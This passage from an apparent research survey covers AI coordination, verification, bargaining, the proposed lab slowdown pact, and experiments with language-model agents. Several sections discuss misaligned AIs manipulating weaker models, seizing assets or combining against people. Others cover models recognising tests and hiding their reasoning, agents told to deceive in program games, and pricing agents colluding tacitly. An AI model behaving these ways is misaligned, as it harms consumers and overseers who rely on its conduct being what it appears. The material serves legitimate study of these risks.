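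Participants preferred the AI's statements to those by human mediators about 56% of the time, and rated them higher for clarity and fairness. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were less divided after the process than before. The AI's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their support, but its revised statements gave too much weight to minority views.

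A 56% preference is modest. The researchers thought the main benefit was that AI could make deliberation quick, fair and possible on a large scale, which would help most where people are numerous and slow. But the participants were looking for a statement they could all endorse. They weren't dividing a prize or relying on each other to keep a promise, so we can learn little about bargaining or enforcement from the experiment.

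Language models have improved greatly since 2023, but people's attention is still limited. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Its solution is to let AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which saves time but requires people to trust that their representatives understand them.

Other critics question the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's objection that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at it. A system that searches for the most agreeable statement may hide a disagreement that people need to discuss.

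### Rival developers who would slow down together

Agreements between people can also affect how much power AIs get, and when. Suppose five companies are racing to build more capable AI. If all five slow down, each gets 10. A company that slows down while any rival keeps racing gets 0. A company that races gets 8 if all the others slow down and 4 otherwise.

Each of the five companies would rather they all slowed down, but will do so only if it is more than two-thirds sure that all four rivals will too. If it is 90% sure of each rival separately, it is only 66% sure of all four, so it races. If a confidential auditor raises its confidence in each rival to 95%, it is 81% sure of all four, so it slows down. The same applies to the other companies, so a small improvement in verification can stop the race.

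If racing alone were worth 12, verification would not be enough, because a company would race even if it were certain that its rivals had slowed down. The agreement would also need a penalty of more than 2 for cheating, or a credible threat that the others would start racing again.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that once AI automates AI research, its abilities could grow faster than people can understand or control. Each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

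John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter because it would help establish common knowledge that such tools may be needed. Common knowledge matters in the five-company example because each company's choice depends on what it thinks the others will do. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies.

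#### From a letter to commitments

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed giving outside evaluators roughly the same access to AI companies that employees have. The evaluators would work inside a company to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, much as supervisors sometimes do in banks. This is a human version of the confidential auditor, and Amodei calls it the key step for making any slowdown verifiable. Anthropic committed to giving this access without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised to match the commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

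The companies still have to choose terms. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had described to employees three proposals the industry was discussing, and predicted that it would be hard to get every leading developer to agree on one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggested a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones.

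Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of the waiting period in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). In the group's model, it delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would cause delays of about two and four weeks, respectively, if it stayed in place throughout the period of rapid progress. These estimates are very uncertain.

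Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so an agreement between American companies would probably not be enough. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Extra time could also improve humans' position in deals with AIs. If developers slow down, AIs will take longer to become strong enough to take over, and people will have more time to work out how to make offers that AIs can believe and how to check whether an AI has kept its side of a deal.

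### Safety pacts, cartels and coups

An agreement to slow down for safety can look much like an agreement to limit competition. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs don't claim the safety concerns are fake. They rely on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver.

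AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an exemption. Law360 reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect the leading companies from competitors (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

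In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, asked antitrust experts whether such agreements need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse to set standards that limit competition.

The critics may be right about the companies' motives even if a slowdown would make people safer. A tool that helps companies agree and check on each other works the same way whatever their purpose, and outsiders may not be able to tell what that purpose is.

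Forethought warns that coordination tools could also help criminals work together or a small group plan a coup. It notes that small groups with clear interests already find it fairly easy to act together. If humans have more to gain than AIs because they currently coordinate less well, then the general public should gain more than these small groups for the same reason.

But the tools could also make it less risky for plotters to recruit. Suppose the leader of a coup has to approach five officers, and each has a 20% chance of reporting the plot. The chance that none of them does is only 33%. A confidential matchmaking tool could avoid most of that risk by finding officers who were already sympathetic and introducing them only once it had found enough.

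*Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is more optimistic. The organisation guesses that truly malicious people are uncommon, and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstandings or from overlooking a less harmful solution. That may be true of many wars, but it is less reassuring about cartels, because their members can want higher prices without being malicious.

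### Who gets the tools first

Forethought expects businesses to adopt AI negotiators and arbitrators because they save money. Governments and large groups of the public have weaker commercial reasons to adopt them, and using them at that scale may take a lot of expensive computing. Confidential verification may also need a large investment before it is useful, and its benefits are spread across society, so Forethought thinks governments or philanthropists may have to pay for it.

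Those who get coordination tools late can lose out even if everyone eventually has the same tools. Suppose a landlord would accept a rent as low as 900 and a tenant would pay up to 1,200, and without help they settle on 1,050. If only the landlord has a skilled AI negotiator, the rent might be 1,150. The tenant may get one in time for the next lease, but won't get back the extra rent already paid. Unequal terms in a treaty or constitution could do more lasting harm, because these agreements last much longer than leases.

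Even if a coordination tool is worth more to humans, AIs could gain more from it for years by adopting it sooner. In the example with 100 possible deals, the tool is worth 1,665 a year to humans and 465 to AIs. If AIs adopt it at once and humans take ten years, AIs gain 4,650 before humans gain anything. Humans would then need almost four more years to catch up, assuming the AIs hadn't used their lead to change the rules.

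Honest tools may also be slow to spread because the first people to use honest delegates might get worse deals. One commenter on the sketches pointed out that a person negotiating without a delegate can exaggerate or back out later, while a verifiably honest delegate can't. One author replied that a delegate could still keep information private and could build a reputation for honesty over far more deals than any one person makes.

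### More openings for misaligned AIs

Another commenter argued that the tools could leave society more vulnerable even if AIs had no advantage in coordination. When AIs negotiate contracts, settle disputes and monitor compliance, a misaligned AI has many more systems to try to influence. The commenter compared this to digital banking, which probably gave hackers more to attack, and thought it good that the computers near nuclear weapons are primitive.

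The danger could be greatest where a capable AI deals with a weaker, obedient one. A city might leave its purchasing to an old, cheap model that does what people tell it. A supplier's much more capable, misaligned AI might find wording that gets the old model to accept terrible terms. If the arbitrator runs on the same old model, the same wording might work there too, without a second misaligned AI being involved.

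People could lose overall even if coordination tools benefit humans and AIs equally. Suppose the tools bring each group 100 per year, but people also let AI-run systems manage assets worth 10,000. If there is a 2% chance each year that a misaligned AI gains control of those assets, people's expected loss is 200 a year, twice what they gain.

One author agreed that the concerns are serious but was more worried for now about people manipulating the systems. Many of the tools could run on models not much more capable than today's, and the author thought effective scheming would require much greater ability. People could also run older, cheaper models alongside newer ones and investigate when their answers differ. This would help against a new model with hidden aims, but less against an outsider who can fool both models in the same way.

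### Design choices that could tilt the balance

Forethought calls its tools "defense-favoured" because it doesn't want to speed up every kind of coordination technology. It considers transparent tools for group discussion fairly safe, since other people can watch for abuse. Confidential tools carry more risk, but companies can't verify each other's secrets without them. Matchmaking tools can expose users to exploitation by companies or governments if too many people can see what users want, but they can let criminals find each other safely if nobody can see it. Forethought suggests controlling who sees which information, but isn't sure how best to do it.

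An agreement can be public even when the evidence behind it is secret. AI companies could publish the terms of a slowdown and the questions an auditor will ask, while keeping their research private. A price-fixing cartel couldn't publish its terms without inviting prosecution. At present, though, openness carries legal risks for AI companies too. The plaintiffs in the antitrust case describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Clear guidance from regulators would reduce the legal risk of being open about a genuine safety agreement.

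Wide access matters most for tools that find weaknesses in rules. Forethought imagines a system that predicts how people might abuse a constitution or a company's charter. If everyone has the system, they can fix the weaknesses it finds, but a would-be autocrat who alone has it can use it to see where to attack. 80,000 Hours expects the most powerful groups to get better tools than everyone else by default, and recommends a deliberate effort to give more people access to them.

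Humans may also benefit from starting early, because people need time to learn to trust an arbitrator. 80,000 Hours argues that even a few months could determine whether companies can verify safety commitments before anyone builds dangerous AI. The tools may arrive too late if people wait for the market to supply them. Forethought adds that someone will probably build them anyway, perhaps with less care. But 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this work could speed up the development of dangerous AI abilities, such as planning, and recommends choosing projects that contribute less to them.

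The tools also might not help enough in time. *Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion...?*, a short forum post, suggests that AI might greatly improve human coordination before it becomes extremely capable. A sceptical reader replied that people have long tried very hard to solve coordination problems, and that these might be the last problems AI helps them solve.

Forethought expects that speeding up some versions of the tools would do more good than harm, but it calls the overall effect an open question and has seen no convincing analysis of which versions are best. The effect is hard to judge partly because the tools could strengthen individuals and small groups relative to states and other large organisations. Whether that would be an improvement depends on who gains power and how they would use it.

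## Can AIs verify and enforce each other's promises?

Forethought's confidential auditor, Dai's jointly built successor and Davidson's human offers all depend on one party being able to check what another says. Fearon's two obstacles to a deal are private information, which makes a deal hard to find, and commitment problems, which make it hard to rely on. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, notes that the two often occur together, and that solving one can sometimes make up for not solving the other.

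### When both sides can bluff

Suppose a firm owns a dataset that is worth either 0 or 80 to the firm and either 20 or 100 to a buyer. Each side knows its own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. A sale could benefit both sides unless the dataset is worth 80 to the firm and 20 to the buyer.

A mediator asks the seller and the buyer for their figures and sets a price. A seller whose figure is 80 needs at least 80, and a buyer whose figure is 20 will pay at most 20. The only price left to choose is p, the price when a seller whose figure is 0 meets a buyer whose figure is 100.

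A seller at 0 who tells the truth gets 20 from a buyer at 20 and p from a buyer at 100, each half the time. If the seller claims to be at 80, it loses the sale to the buyer at 20 but gets 80 from the buyer at 100, for an average of 40. Lying therefore earns the seller more unless p is at least 60. Likewise, a buyer at 100 gains more by claiming to be at 20 unless p is at most 40. No price meets both conditions. If both lie, they lose a sale that would have created a gain of 100.

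The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general version of this in 1983. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller whose possible values span continuous, overlapping ranges. If both are free to walk away and no outsider adds money, no procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile sale goes through. For example, if each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best possible procedure completes a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. It misses 44% of the worthwhile sales, but these are the least valuable and account for only 16% of the possible gains.

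Greater intelligence doesn't help here, because the theorem already assumes that both sides reason perfectly. But it also assumes that neither side can prove its value. If both sides could prove their values, a seller whose value is 0 could no longer claim it is 80. The mediator could then split every gain equally, at prices of 10, 50 and 90, and no worthwhile sale would fail.

Parties who can prove facts about themselves often have reason to do so without being asked. Suppose a seller's item is worth either 0 or 80. A seller whose item is worth 80 wants to prove it, because that justifies a high price, so the buyer can infer that a silent seller's item is worth 0. Economists call this unravelling. It can break down if proof is expensive, or if the buyer can't tell whether a silent seller had any proof to offer.

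#### Disclosure with conditions attached

Unravelling can also fail because the evidence reveals too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which country A proposes a division of territory to country B. A doesn't know whether B's army is weak or strong. B could let A's inspectors see its army, but the inspectors would also learn which of two sites is B's weak point.

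Suppose A is considering a sneak attack on one of two sites and thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. It would gain 6 by attacking the right site and lose 10 by attacking the wrong one. It would lose 2 on average by guessing, so it doesn't attack. An inspection would show A which site to attack, so a strong B keeps the inspectors out. But then A can't verify that B is strong. If A thinks B is probably weak, it offers B too little, and a strong B goes to war.

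B could safely show its army to A if A had already bound itself not to exploit what it learned. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each side submits a device that can examine the other's device. If both devices have the required form, they reveal their owners' secrets to each other and carry out an agreed deal. If one side submits something else, it learns nothing and the other side punishes it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any efficient deal that leaves each side at least as well off as it would be under this punishment. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem no longer rules out an efficient deal, because the deal depends on proven facts instead of claims.

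Devices that must match exactly are as fragile as Tennenholtz's exact-copy program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also adapt Oesterheld's simulating program, which is slightly exploitable because it cooperates outright with a small probability e. If the highest payoff in the game is 100, a cheating opponent can gain at most about 2 when e is 1% and 23 when e is 10%.

An AI that shows its code to prove how it will behave may also reveal its secrets. To avoid this, it could keep the secrets in a separate module, or two AIs could place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other completely but report only what both sides' conditions allow. If a copy tried to send out anything more, the box would delete its contents.

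DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's AIs nor today's human institutions are transparent enough for such devices. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that AIs may be unable to reveal their source code in practice, and that different AIs may make commitments in incompatible ways.

#### Forgetting on purpose

An AI might also be able to learn a secret and then prove that it has forgotten it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) applies this idea to a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in selling information. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying, but has no reason to pay after seeing it.

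Suppose a security firm has found a flaw in a bank's software. The bank could send an AI delegate to read the firm's report inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. The hardware can also prove to outsiders which code it is running. If the delegate accepts the price, the bank gets the report. If not, the system deletes everything the delegate learned, so the firm would know that its report had not leaked, and the bank would learn only that its delegate had rejected the price.

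Country B could use the same method. An AI inspector could measure the strength of B's army, report only that to A, and forget the weak point.

Forgetting could also speed up bargaining. People sometimes reject good offers to build a reputation for toughness, and an AI that verifiably forgot past offers couldn't use them to do this. But forgetting can also help one side at the other's expense. A monopoly's customers may delay buying because they expect it to cut its price later for those who held out. Schlegel and Sun note that a monopoly able to forget its buyers' identities might avoid this and keep its price high.

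Much of the hardware already exists. Running a language model in a protected environment on Nvidia's Hopper chips slows it by no more than 7%. But researchers have extracted secrets from such environments by measuring how long operations take or watching which parts of memory a program uses. A bank might accept that risk for a software report, but a country might not for the location of its weakest point.

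#### Sending a delegate

People can't prove that they have forgotten something, but they can send AI delegates that can. This could put humans on roughly equal terms with AIs when the facts are in documents or sensor readings.

It is harder for people to prove what they want. A buyer can prove its bank balance, but not how much it values a dataset. Its delegate can prove what the buyer told it, but the buyer may have lied. An AI's goals, however, depend on its network and instructions, which it could in principle let others inspect. This could give AIs a large advantage if anyone could work out an AI's goals from its network.

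Delegates may also represent people badly. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe economist Annie Liang's model in which AI "clones" look for partners on people's behalf. The clones can search an unlimited pool, but they copy their owners imperfectly. When people differ in enough ways, even small errors make the clones so unreliable that a person does better by meeting just two candidates.

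Owners may also misuse their control over a delegate. Hadfield and Koh point out that people often gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager to agree than they are. If a buyer and a seller each build a delegate that insists on 60% of the gains, they get no deal.

### Reading another network's intentions

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explains.

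Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one method. It trains one copy of the model under study to describe a snapshot of the model's internal activity in words, and a second copy to rebuild the snapshot from those words alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the descriptions have to carry information about the snapshot. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases in which the model internally treated its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and other methods supported the finding.

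However, training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, and Anthropic's team doesn't consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Promises are also harder to verify than present thoughts. A snapshot of an AI's thoughts might show that it currently intends to keep a deal, but not what it will do after more training, or when it first sees a way to cheat.

A rival AI would also need a copy of the network to use this method, and companies guard their most valuable networks closely. Developers already have copies of their own AIs, so for now these tools help people check their own AIs more than they help rival companies' AIs check each other. But an AI can't inspect its developer's brain, so people still need contracts or money in escrow to make their own promises believable.

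People's access also matters more as AIs reveal less in what they write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

#### Reading programs instead

Two AIs don't have to read each other's networks if they can hand a decision to short programs and read those instead, as in program equilibrium. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested how well language models understand such programs. The models read 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with about 88% of its predictions correct, and 84% when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

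Whether 88% is good enough depends on the stakes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, players score 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and its partner 0. Suppose a player reads its partner's program, cooperates only if it judges the program honest, and judges correctly 88% of the time. An honest partner then averages 0.88 × 3 = 2.64, while a cheat averages less, at 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.48. But if a successful cheat scored 50, cheating would average 6.88, and players would have to judge correctly more than 96% of the time for honesty to score higher.

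Newer models may well be that accurate on the same test. But the strategies came from a research library, and nobody wrote them to fool a language model. An AI with a lot to gain from cheating would have a strong reason to write a misleading program.

The researchers also had agents write programs to play against each other. In each run, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 played ten matches, and each could see its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it helped. The deceivers took some advantage of the honest agents but didn't do much better than their opponents.

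The agents' programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first match. After that, the agents relied more on their opponents' past behaviour, much as people do because they can't read each other's minds.

The researchers then calculated which kind of agent would spread if successful kinds multiplied. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a more complicated game, where players collect coins on a grid, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. Being able to read code therefore didn't guarantee that honest agents would prevail.

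These experiments guaranteed that the program an agent displayed was the one that played the game. Elsewhere, AIs would have to prove this. A program also binds an AI only in what the program controls. For example, it can release money from an account on a certain date, but it can't stop the AI from secretly building weapons.

### Treaty bots

AIs that can't read each other might design a new AI together to enforce their agreement. Assadi calls this a treaty bot and finds it the most intriguing proposal for coordination between AIs, but doubts that it would remove the problem.

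Assadi's worry about hidden flaws matters most when a bot controls a lot. Suppose a treaty would be worth 30 to an AI, but the bot would control assets worth 1,000 to it. The AI should refuse if it thinks there is more than a 3% chance that another party has built in a flaw that would make the AI lose all those assets. AIs might therefore use treaty bots for many limited agreements long before they trusted one with all their resources.

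Assadi also objects that less sophisticated parties may be unable to design the bot or inspect it properly. This would affect weaker AIs as well as humans. These parties could insist on a design simple enough to check, such as a program that only holds deposits, but a simple bot can enforce only simple agreements. If they stayed out instead, the strongest AIs would have treaties that nobody else could safely join.

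Anyone with a copy of an AI's network can measure everything inside it and try it in thousands of situations, which nobody can do with a brain. Assadi isn't sure that sharing networks gives AIs any advantage, since people can scan human brains too, but that comparison seems too pessimistic about AIs. A copy might still recognise that it is in a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did, and behave better than it otherwise would.

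### Committing before bargaining begins

Reliable promises would let AIs keep the deals they make, but could also stop them from reaching deals at all. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, explains how this could happen, using a model of two AIs, Alice and Bob. The model assumes that they have no private information and make only promises that others can believe. This removes both of Fearon's obstacles, but Alice and Bob can still end up fighting.

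Before Alice and Bob bargain, each can commit to a rule for bargaining. Alice's rule might be to demand everything if she can prove that Bob's program would give in, and otherwise to fight unless she gets at least half. Once each knows the other's rule, they exchange demands. If Alice's rule requires 50% and Bob's requires 70%, neither can back down.

Some invented payoffs show why an AI would take this risk. Alice and Bob are dividing 100, and a fight would leave each with 20. If neither commits in advance, they split equally. If only Alice commits to demanding 70, Bob accepts 30, because that is better than fighting. If both commit to 70, they fight. If q is the chance that Bob has committed, committing is worth

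20q + 70(1 − q)

to Alice, and waiting is worth 30q + 50(1 − q). Committing is better whenever q is below two thirds. If both AIs think the other is probably still undecided, both commit and they fight.

They could avoid this by watching each other's commitments, but each may have reason not to. Suppose Alice is still working out a sophisticated rule and can't yet commit to it. Bob might quickly commit to a high demand, hoping she will adapt to it. If she shows him that she isn't receiving information about his commitments, he has less reason to do this. But Bob can do the same, and then both may choose their demands without knowing what the other has committed to.

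DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the AIs can read each other's source code, or that they will settle on a stable outcome. The model leaves out reputation and developers' choices, either of which might make the AIs more cautious. AIs could also add a clause to their commitments to renegotiate instead of fighting if their demands clash. The clause would need careful design, because an AI that expects a clash to do it little harm has less reason to moderate its demands.

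Even AIs that avoid hasty commitments might disagree about what is fair. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* gives the example of an AI that favours the largest total gain and another that favours an equal split. Each might reject any other deal to avoid being exploited. They could try to agree on a standard of fairness first, but every standard favours one of them, so they would face the same dispute. They might also start with different assumptions about each other's secrets, so that one mistakes the other's serious threat for a bluff.

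Such mismatches are more likely between AIs that different companies trained separately. Developers could prevent some of them by training their AIs to use compatible rules. *Coordination challenges* argues that developers are better placed to do this now than the AIs will be later, because developers don't yet know which rule would favour them. This would help AIs coordinate, which prevents wars between them but could also make it easier for them to combine against people.

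### Giving language models a contract

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests what enforcement adds. In its game, CT-Bench, two AIs cross a board of sixteen squares. Every square except the start and the goal is red or blue, and a player must give up a chip of the same colour to enter it. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't gets nothing.

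Six language models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards of a game in which players can promise to pay for some of each other's moves, but nothing forces them to keep these promises. On average, players failed to make 32% of the promised payments, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. So being copies of the same model was not enough to make the players trustworthy, at least when the researchers had told each player to maximise its own score.

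The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, a separate language model turned the agreement into a list of payments, which the game made automatically. The players' joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 79% of games, up from 61% without a contract.

When the contract stayed in ordinary language and the separate model interpreted it during play, both players reached the goal in only 46% of these games. Under either kind of contract, each player promised to cover about 1.3 squares on average, although its partner needed two. Players with automatic contracts usually went on to arrange the rest, but those with ordinary-language contracts made fewer further offers and often refused to trade because they already had a contract.

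On some boards, one player could reach the goal alone but the other needed help. Automatic contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. The stronger player could have demanded more for its help, but the models often accepted equal exchanges. Without contracts, no model ever left both players on these boards better off than playing alone would have.

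CT-Bench shows the value of something like a court. The game enforced the AIs' contracts, so they didn't inspect each other's code or build an enforcer. People could benefit from the same kind of enforcement. All but one of the models played each board only once with each kind of contract. Most were also small or about a year old, so stronger models might do much better with or without contracts.

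### Cooperation without promises

AIs can sometimes cooperate without making or checking promises. Suppose two shops each earn 5 a week at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 10 that week, but the other then cuts its price too and both earn 1 a week. By the end of the third week, the shop that cut its price first has earned 12, instead of the 15 it would have earned at the high price. If both shops expect this, they can keep prices high without discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion.

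It seems to happen in real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did.

Language models can collude on prices without being told to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises earlier experiments by Sara Fish and colleagues, in which models kept prices above the competitive level. The models' written reasoning often mentioned the danger of a price war. When the researchers inserted such warnings into a model's reasoning, it charged more, which suggests that reasoning about retaliation helped cause the high prices. Small changes to the instructions also had a large effect.

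Other details of how a firm uses a model can matter just as much. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer and simpler pricing algorithms usually end up competing hard. Language models kept prices high when they set a new price every round and could see the full history of their rival's prices. But when two models saw only summaries and chose a range of prices for the next 25 rounds, they pushed each other's prices down towards cost.

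Some models that used different methods still kept prices up. One set a high price, and the other learned to stay just below it and take the customers. The first then occasionally cut its price to win some back. Both charged more than their costs throughout.

Differences between agents often make collusion harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two patient agents raised prices by 22% when both ran on DeepSeek-R1 and by 57% when both ran on a newer model. Pairing different kinds of agent generally weakened the effect. But a difference in model size could strengthen it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Collusion also tends to be harder with more firms.

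*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) likewise found that language models tended to cooperate in two competitive games when they had the opportunity, although the results depended on the model and its instructions. AIs might also coordinate without the people monitoring them noticing. That would be harder to detect in AIs that do more of their thinking without writing it down.

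These experiments show that AIs can cooperate at the expense of people outside the arrangement. But the models were acting for firms, so the extra profits would go to those firms, and their customers would lose out. Tacit collusion also depends on repeated interaction, and an AI betrayed in a successful plot to seize power might have no later chance to retaliate.

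## How AIs and humans fare in bargaining experiments

Before anyone can check a promise, the parties have to choose partners and agree on terms. Researchers have measured how people and language models do both in games, in a small market with real goods and in a simulated office. In December 2025, Hadfield and Koh still thought there was too little evidence on how even the AI agents of the time behaved. There is more evidence now, but the AIs in these experiments almost always pursue goals that a researcher or an owner gave them.

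### What an AI label costs

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people in the United States bargain in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. The value of each point fell from about 25 pence to nothing during the first two minutes of a round. Each group stayed together for ten rounds, and one round chosen at random determined each person's bonus.

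The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but people made every decision. Players didn't know which label their opponents saw for them. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to the label, not how well AIs bargain.

In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of 72.5 pence a round, about 18% less than the 87.9 pence earned by players labelled human. The gap began with the opening offers. Players labelled human who faced one opponent with each label offered 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. Players labelled AI made similar offers of 3.2 and 2.6, as one would expect from people who didn't know their own label.

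Other players could leave an "AI" out of a deal or include it on worse terms. Players labelled human had a place in the final deal in 88.2% of rounds, but players labelled AI had one in only 83.5%. This difference accounts for 29% of the gap, and worse terms account for the other 71%. Players labelled AI got less even in agreements that all three players accepted, so most of the disadvantage would remain if a rule guaranteed AIs a place in every deal.

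The label cost about 22 pence a round in groups with two humans and one AI, and about 12 pence in groups with two AIs and one human. The cost didn't clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

Players labelled human who faced one human and one AI opponent made 63% of their two-player deals with the human. This did not clearly earn them more, since they kept about as many points in deals with either kind of partner. Godazgar and colleagues can't tell whether people cared less about an AI's earnings or expected an AI to settle for less. Either way, the preference gives human–human coordination some help that doesn't depend on technology. But it could hurt people in the bidding contest that Davidson and Finnveden debated, if it leads them to offer an AI less than its cooperation is worth.

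#### People behind the label

Some groups read that the AIs acted independently, and others that the AIs were delegates making decisions for a human. The gap was 16.0 pence with independent AIs and 14.8 pence with delegates. This difference could easily be chance, so it isn't good evidence that people are more generous when a human stands to gain. However, a test to rule out a modest benefit from the delegate description narrowly failed.

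If a person would earn 87.9 pence a round in person and 72.5 pence when labelled as an AI, an AI delegate has to bargain 21% better than its owner to break even. This penalty for the AI label may not be permanent, since Godazgar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it shrank or disappeared when the AIs behaved fairly or the group shared norms of cooperation.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

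A person can avoid the penalty if nobody knows about the delegate. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave people real AI help and hid it from the other players. In their game, 243 people in groups of three traded coloured chips, which each player valued differently. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two accepted or declined.

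Each group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. All three ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could always choose not to use them.

When asked which kind of AI help they would use again, 44% of participants chose the adviser and only 19% chose the delegate. Yet only the delegate seemed to help. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI captured 54% of the gains that ideal trading would have produced. Access to delegates added about 8 percentage points, access to coaches about 3, and access to advisers less than 1. Even the delegates' effect isn't statistically significant after correcting for testing three kinds of help at once.

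Zhu and colleagues think that people filtered out good advice. Players tended to favour cautious, equal swaps, such as one chip for one, which look fair but miss possible gains. They changed 29% of the adviser's proposals, and only 31% changed their own proposal after hearing from the coach. Time pressure may have contributed, because the AI took about 10 seconds of a 60-second turn.

Delegates may even have helped people who didn't use them. In games where delegates were available, players who made all their own proposals earned 22% more than players in the all-human groups. That difference isn't significant after correction either, and it may have arisen because skilled bargainers were more likely to play for themselves.

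Access to a delegate raised a player's own gains by about 16% on average, or about 24% after adjusting for players who never used it. Both figures are close to the 21% that a visible delegate would need to make up for its label, so it isn't clear that people who use delegates openly would come out ahead. This comparison is rough, because the 16% and 24% estimates are statistically uncertain and the two experiments used different games.

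### Markets where agents trade for people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and which of their belongings they wanted to sell, and the company gave each of them $100 to spend. Their AI agents then advertised and haggled on Slack without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

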